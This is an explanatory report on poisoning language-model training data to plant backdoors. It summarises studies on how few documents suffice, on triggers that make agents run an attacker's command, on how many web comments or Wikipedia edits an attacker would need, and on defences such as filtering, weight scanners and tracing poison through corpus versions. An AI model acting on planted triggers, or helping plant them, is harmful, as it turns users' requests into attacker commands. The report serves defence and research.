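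At every model size, poisoning succeeded with 250 documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

Anthropic describes the behaviours planted in the study as "low-stakes", so the study did not show that 250 documents can make a model do something dangerous. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

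*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could cause a harmful behaviour that would survive later training on clean data. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make an agent issue the attacker's command when the trigger appeared. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if any attempt produced the command.

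When poison made up 0.1% of the training text and the trigger was wording that could occur naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest agent and 13.1% in the smallest. A rare string of characters worked as a trigger on only 10.5% of prompts, even in the largest agent.

However, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried smaller amounts with the rare string, training one model for each. With 2,500 documents, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for a matching run with the full amount. A run with 20 times as many documents succeeded on only 0.8%, so the success rates for small amounts are noisy.

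The 2,500 documents were short, totalling about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Similar amounts of poisoned text therefore produced a reliable gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study but a barely working command backdoor in this one. It is reasonable to treat 250 documents as a warning about simple backdoors, but not as a general threshold.

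An attacker must also get the documents into the corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on a random web page would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. When they replaced those comments with poison in stored copies, text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but they posted nothing on real websites, where spam filters and moderators might lower the rate. By comparison, getting 250 poisoned articles into one English Wikipedia dump at a 6.5%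 success rate would take about 3,800 edits, which moderators would probably notice.

The two 2026 studies have conflicting results on model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable after post-training. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company's products to another's, and found that the smallest model kept about 40% of that bias after clean fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary fine-tuning conversations can weaken a general bias but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they have little effect on the backdoor.

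### Defences before training

| Defence | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised or delayed snapshots | Control over timing, and moderators who review edits | Vandalism that moderators soon undo | Subtle edits, neglected pages, sites without moderators |
| Source selection | A record of each document's origin | Poison on unknown sites and open comment pages | Poison on trusted sites |
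| Content filtering | The text, before training starts | Gibberish, repetition and other odd text | Poison that reads like ordinary text |
| Training with a proven limit | Many models, each trained on a separate part of the data | The effect of any poison, up to a set number of records | Larger attacks |
| Detection from model internals | The model's weights | Many backdoors with a fixed output | Backdoors with varied outputs, or ones built to evade the scan |
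| Tests of the finished model | Permission to run the model | Bad behaviour on ordinary prompts | Bad behaviour that needs an unknown trigger |

Carlini and colleagues suggested two changes to Wikipedia's snapshots. One is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that attackers can't predict when an article will be copied. Moderators took an average of 2.5 hours to undo vandalism, so a bad edit would be live for about a tenth of the day, and the researchers estimate that 89.5% of articles would be safe. The remaining 10.5% is more than the 6.5% of articles they estimated that frontrunning could poison on the existing schedule. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 6.5% was a deliberately low estimate, but there is little reason to think from them that random order alone would help much.

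Delaying the snapshot looks more promising. Wikipedia would copy each article, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. According to the researchers, of the edits that moderators eventually reverse, about 50% are undone within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in a dump to a fifth. The curator should hash both the first copy and the corrected one, and record the corrections as authorised changes.

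A training team can do this without waiting for Wikipedia. Before using a dump, it can check each article's later edits and replace any revision that moderators have since undone. Neither method stops an attacker who makes small, plausible edits to articles that few people read.

Most of the web has no moderators, so developers can't wait for them to remove poison. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open training corpus, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. A developer who used only closely edited sources would therefore lose nearly all of the data. Removing comments from web pages would discard much less, since only 3.4% of the sampled pages had any. Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from successive crawls to flag new comments.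 Record hashes make that comparison faster, because software can skip every page whose hash hasn't changed.

Content filters look for poison in the text itself, and their record against careful attackers is poor. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones, with the detectors set to flag the most unusual 2%. Most settings caught none of the poison, which looked like ordinary training data.

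Ordinary quality filters remove a lot of poison, but mainly because they reject most pages, poisoned or not. In the study of web comments, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived it.

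Poisoned examples must push a model in the same direction to have any effect, and this can leave a pattern that a filter can use. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-text data that ranks the examples by several features and removes those near the top of several rankings. It works without information about the attacker's target or how much of the data is poisoned. But the paper predicts that attackers will adapt, and calls filtering an "arms race". In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour in language models without including any example of it in the training data, so a filter that searched the text for that behaviour would find nothing.

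False alarms are less of a problem than missed poison. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of a billion clean records flags 10 million, too many for people to review, but a developer can discard them all and still keep 99% of the corpus. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents, however, a filter must catch 96% of them to leave only 100, the number that failed to produce the gibberish backdoor. None of the filters described here has come close to that rate against poison that reads like normal text.

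### Training with a proven limit

Some training methods limit the effect of poison without having to find it. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists a 2021 method by Levine and Feizi among the defences that work during training. Their method splits the data into separate groups, trains one model on each group, and combines the models' answers by vote. Each record's hash determines its group, so adding a record doesn't move any of the others.

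Each poisoned record can then affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. Guaranteeing that the answer withstands 250 poisoned records requires a lead of more than 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. With a corpus of a billion records, each model would learn from only about two million.

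This is the only defence in the table with a mathematical guarantee, which holds for any kind of poison. It suits classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. It would be difficult to apply to a large language model, because 501 models writing free text would rarely agree word for word, and each would be much weaker than one trained on the whole corpus.

### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

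Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in Hu and colleagues' study averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of clean prompts.

Overall language quality is no better a guide to poisoning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the drop in quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. The shares tested were larger than those in backdoor studies, but if the pattern holds at smaller shares, a few hundred poisoned documents would lower quality too little to notice.

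Developers with access to a model's weights can also scan the model for backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner also reconstructed the triggers for most of the six models tested that were backdoored to write insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. An attacker who knows how a scanner works may be able to design a backdoor that evades it.

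*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method of looking for a backdoor's trigger. In one test, the top results were phrases related to the real trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could still search the training data for similar phrases.

Researchers can test defences against backdoors on *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English-French language models. Its developers deliberately planted harmless backdoors that switch the output language, using 25,600 poisoned samples for each. In the larger models, the triggers worked more than 98% of the time. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal passes through one of these models separately from its normal processing of language, so a scan for language-related activity would miss it. *LLM Forensics*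 (2026) found that the internal features that best reveal a trigger are often not the ones that control the behaviour, so a developer who can detect a backdoor may be unable to switch it off.

Hu and colleagues think it more practical to monitor and restrict what an agent does, because nobody can guarantee clean training data. For example, a developer can run the agent in an isolated environment and require a person to approve risky commands. These limits can prevent damage even if nobody finds the poison, but they don't help with a chatbot that gives biased advice.

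### Tracing one poisoned document

Once someone finds poison, fixity records can show which versions of the corpus contain it, which models were trained on it and roughly when it was added. For example, a company's assistant might recommend a fraudulent website whenever a user mentions a certain bank. The company might then search its training text for the website's name and find it in a copy of the bank's Wikipedia article.

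Version 1 of the corpus uses Wikipedia's April 2026 export, version 2 adds the July export, and version 3 adds October's. The team hashes the poisoned record and finds that hash in the manifests for versions 2 and 3. Moderators had repaired the article long before October, but the deduplication software removes only identical texts, so version 3 contains both the poisoned July copy and the clean October one.

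To find out how the poison got in, the team follows the signed processing records from version 2 back to the July export. Wikimedia's new exports come with a list of SHA-256 hashes (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, 2025). The hash of the company's stored file matches the one in a copy of the list that the company saved elsewhere in July. This rules out tampering in the company's storage after the download, so the team can look for the cause on Wikipedia instead of investigating the company's staff. If the hashes had differed, the team would have started with the company's access logs.

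The article's history shows that an anonymous user added the website late on 30 June and that a moderator removed it 25 minutes later. The team can check the same user's other edits for more poison. It should also save a copy of the history, because Wikimedia Phabricator's *Document edit history shift* warns that Wikipedia's stored edit history can sometimes change. For a web page with no public history, the team could only say that the poison arrived between the last clean capture and the first poisoned one.

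The company's training logs record the root hash of the corpus used in each run and the order in which the model read the records:

| Training run | Corpus | Poisoned record | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Version 1 | Not in the data | Keep the model |
| B | Version 2 | Read at step 61,200 of 100,000 | Look for a saved state from before that step |
| C | Version 3 | Due at step 48,000; the run is at step 12,000 | Pause and remove the record |

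If the logs contained only the name of the corpus, the team could not tell runs A, B and C apart. Without the reading order, it would have to treat run C as poisoned too.

One document is unlikely to have caused the behaviour alone, so suppose the team eventually finds 250. If they were in random order, run B probably read the first around step 400, so returning to a state before any poison would mean retraining almost from the start. By step 40,000, the model would have read about 100. That was too few to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but it might be enough for a different behaviour, so restarting run B is safer. Run C has probably read about 30. The team could remove the other 220 and continue, but it should then test the finished model with the known trigger.

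The data is easier to repair than the models. Returning to version 1 would remove the poison, but also all the good text added since April. The team can instead build a version 4 without the 250 poisoned records and sign a list of what it removed. If it also wants to replace them with clean text from an older Wikipedia dump, it may need to have kept its own copy. In 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017* noted that the foundation deletes dumps after about six months.

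Hashes match only identical copies, so the team also has to search for the website's name in translations, quotations and lightly edited versions of the article. Once it has a full list, it can publish plain SHA-256 hashes of the poisoned texts. Other developers can then check their corpora for exact copies without the company republishing them.
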